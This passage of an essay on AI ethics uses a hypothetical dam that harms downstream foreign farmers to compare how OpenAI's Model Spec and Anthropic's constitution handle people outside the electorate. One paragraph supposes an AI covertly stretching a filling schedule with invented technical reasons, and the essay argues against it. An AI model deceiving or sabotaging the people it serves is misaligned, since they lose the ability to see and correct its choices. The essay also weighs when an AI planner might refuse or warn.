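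The farmers can't give the model instructions, though. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds the application, then the user's. OpenAI (2025) set out this order in an earlier version of the Spec, under which text that reaches the model only in a document has no authority. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds the order fundamentally unchanged. So if the ministry uploaded a petition from 2 million farmers, the model could treat it as evidence of what they want but would have no duty to follow it.

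Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI now lets users explicitly override a rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which no user could override before. The change may matter little in practice, and the rule fits accidents, such as deleting the wrong file, better than it fits the expected result of a dam. Still, a ministry that wanted a plan with no mention of the neighbours could try to use the change. Under another new rule, which helps the farmers a little, a model should treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless it is explicitly told otherwise. A model that suspected the dam was a test question should therefore plan as if the farmers existed.

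OpenAI also has "red lines", which it did not change in October, that bar any use of its models for genocide, war crimes, torture or persecution. A model that kept to them could not have planned the killing at Mytilene, even though Athens's lawful assembly ordered it. The red lines don't mention animals, and they don't cover a foreigner who loses her living to a lawful project. OpenAI also wants its models to avoid violating applicable laws, but a dam can be legal where it is built and still breach a river treaty, and the upstream and downstream states might disagree about which law applies.

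Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company prefers broad principles to specific rules and keeps "hard constraints" for a few extreme cases. One of these constraints, listed in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), forbids helping to attack critical infrastructure such as water systems. Claude would therefore have to refuse a hacker who wanted to shut down the farmers' irrigation pumps. The rule probably would not cover a ministry whose dam left the same pumps dry, so Claude would have to weigh that case.

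Anthropic wants Claude to act for its "principals" (Anthropic, the business that deploys the model, and the user) while taking other people's wellbeing into account. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. So if Claude advised the upstream government in talks about the river, it should not deceive the farmers' delegates, but it would not have to argue for them. Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally. That would include the salmon if they have such interests, whereas it is unclear whether OpenAI's phrase "those affected" includes fish.

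Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether an exercise of power is legitimate by considering whether people gained the power through a fair process, whether elections, courts and the press can check it, and whether they use it openly. The referendum passes all three tests, and would still pass if ten times as many people lived downstream. Claude may also consider whether those with a stake would endorse the action. The farmers' opposition could matter there, but Anthropic doesn't explain whose stake counts, so the boundary problem remains.

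Neither company's documents directly address foreigners harmed by a fair and lawful decision. The documents describe intended behaviour, and as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, OpenAI concedes that the models it sells "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and has specialised models that don't fully fit it, and a water ministry might well use a specialised model.

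### A political choice nobody gave it

If the AI decided that the farmers should have voted and planned the dam accordingly, it would be settling a question that divides philosophers, courts and states, and nobody chose it to do that. Upstream voters can't dismiss it as they could a minister, and the company that trained it may be in a third country.

OpenAI takes a similar position in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality". OpenAI also warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the October revision, that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency.

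An AI's calm, even-handed tone may simply reflect the outlook of the institutions that produced its training material. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) takes seriously the hope that a model trained on the writing of much of the world would be fairer than any minister. The model has no nationality and loses nothing when a river dries up, so it might come close to an impartial "view from everywhere". But Neuman argues that calling its answers unbiased would turn one historical morality into the neutral standard for judging all the others. Neuman also observes that popular support doesn't make a discriminatory policy just. So neither the referendum nor the AI's own opinion can show that the dam is just.

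Valentini argues that who decides and how they decide are separate questions, so a planner can take the farmers seriously without claiming to change who decides. If an engineer at the ministry noticed that a fifth year of filling would save most of the farms, she would tell the minister, and doing so would not overturn the referendum. Under OpenAI's revised Spec, a model should likewise raise overlooked consequences that might change the user's mind, but should not act as if the user had already made the choice it predicts.

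Thucydides reports that the ship carrying the order to kill the men of Mytilene sailed slowly because its crew disliked the errand, which helped the second ship arrive in time with the reprieve. An AI could do something similar by inventing technical reasons for a longer filling period. But it would then be deceiving the people it worked for, who couldn't correct a choice they didn't know about. Anthropic wants Claude to behave like a conscientious objector, who may refuse openly but doesn't lie or sabotage the work. This restriction can mean failing to prevent harm, since a crew that refused openly might have saved nobody if the Athenians had found more willing rowers. The argument for accepting it is that a system that deceives people whenever it thinks the cause is good will also deceive them when it is wrong about the cause.

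Recommending a schedule is harder to keep separate from politics. Suppose a fifth year of filling costs the upstream country 100 million dollars in lost electricity and saves the farmers 150 million. A planner that counts everyone equally will recommend five years, while one that gives citizens enough extra weight will recommend four. By recommending either, the AI takes a side on how far voters may favour their own people. It can at least do so openly by presenting both schedules and explaining how much extra weight for citizens would change its recommendation.

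A fair paragraph about farm losses may not impress the farmers, because it gives them no way to stop the dam. Outsiders such as the Danes near Barsebäck and the Marshall Islanders could also make their case, and it gained them little. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives a similar example involving AI. When police use models trained on biased arrest records, the communities most affected are the least able to get the models corrected.

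This objection seems right wherever a majority knows about the harm and wants the water anyway. Consideration does more good when the harm is easy to avoid or when the voters hadn't noticed it, as with the fifth year of filling. If the ministry publishes the report, the people upstream who voted against the dam can use it too.

An AI that refused to plan the dam might have real power over the result, but its developer would hold that power, not the farmers. The developer writes the rules about when the AI refuses, and could change them in the next version to please a large customer. Farmers who want power need something they control, such as a delegate they elect or a claim they can take to court. An AI could help them prepare the claim.

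### One model on both sides of the border

The farmers' government may be using the same model. The upstream ministry would ask it to defend the dam, and the downstream ministry would ask it to estimate the damage and draft a complaint. A law firm would normally have to turn one of them away, but a developer that sells to most of the world can hardly do that. LaCroix thinks people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost", and argues that conflicts of value and imbalances of power grow as a system serves more people for more purposes.

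Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, all of whom serve people across deep political divides. In the case of the dam, a civil servant works for one government and would draw up its plan, a mediator would help both governments reach a deal, and a judge would decide between them. Claude is closest to the civil servant when a ministry gives it a task, though it might be doing the same job for the opposing ministry in another conversation.

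Both governments can reasonably demand the same facts, so if each asks how much water the farms need, both should get the answer 6. The stricter test Neuman suggests is whether a model's decisions rest on principles that remain defensible when the identities, interests and relative numbers of the groups change. A developer could give the model the same dam case with the two countries' names swapped, then with 500,000 people downstream instead of 2 million. Swapping the names should not change the model's plan, though the smaller population might justify a different one.

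Sharing an AI model creates problems for two ministries even if it treats them equally. When they rely on their own engineers, each can catch the other's mistakes. If both use a model that underestimates how much water evaporates from the reservoir, they may agree on a release schedule that leaves farmers short of water in August. The developer must also keep the upstream ministry's confidential plans out of the downstream ministry's conversations, or neither will trust it. But this also hides the plans from the people with the most to lose from the dam.

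If the AI's developer is based upstream, that country's government can regulate it or order it to stop serving the neighbours, while the downstream government can only complain. The effect of the developer's policies also depends on its market share. With ten competing models, a ministry whose AI refused to plan a dam would use another one. If a single model had no serious rival, its developer's rule against certain dams would work almost like a worldwide law that no electorate had passed, and a policy of planning them for any government that paid would be just as consequential.

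### Questions the planner can answer

An AI, or the official who instructs it, can find out a lot that matters without deciding who should have voted.

- **Who bears the harm?** The answer should include people inside the border who had no vote, such as foreign residents of the flooded valley, as well as animals and people not yet born.
- **How grave is it for each of them?** A loss of 400 million dollars comes to 200 dollars each if it falls evenly on 2 million people, but 40,000 dollars each if it falls on 10,000 households.
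- **Can anyone reverse it?** The ministry can change a filling schedule next year. It can't bring back a species of fish.
- **Have the outsiders had a hearing?** They need a chance to respond to the actual plan, and someone who has to answer them.
- **Does it breach a recognised right?** This is a question for lawyers, and the AI should report any doubt about the answer instead of resolving it in the ministry's favour.

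The table applies these questions to two versions of the dam and two historical decisions. The last row is a judgement about what would be reasonable, and people with different views of the vote might dispute it.

| | Five-year filling | Riverbed dry every August | Freeze on American aid, 2025 | Decree against Mytilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Farmers, in dry years | Farmers, villagers and salmon | Patients abroad | The whole city |
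| How grave? | Some lost harvests | Lost livelihoods, perhaps no drinking water | Illness and death | Death or slavery |
| Reversible? | Mostly | Not if the salmon die out | Not for those who die | No |
| Heard? | Not yet | Not yet | Not before it began | Only through a few ambassadors |
| Recognised right? | Probably not breached | Probably breached if drinking water fails | Hard to find one that patients could enforce | Clearly breached by modern standards |
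| Reasonable response | Plan it and report the risk | Warn, and propose a minimum flow; refuse to cut off drinking water | Warn, and propose a phased withdrawal | Refuse |

The aid freeze is the hardest of the four because the harm was grave and patients had no enforceable right to stop it. Suppose officials had asked an AI to write the letters telling clinics to stop work. It should first have told them how many patients would run out of drugs and when. If they had gone ahead anyway, a defender of the bounded demos would probably want the AI to write the letters, while someone who thinks that withdrawing promised treatment harms people might want it to refuse. Officials can avoid leaving that choice to the AI by deciding beforehand that no such letter goes out until the clinics have had time to reply.
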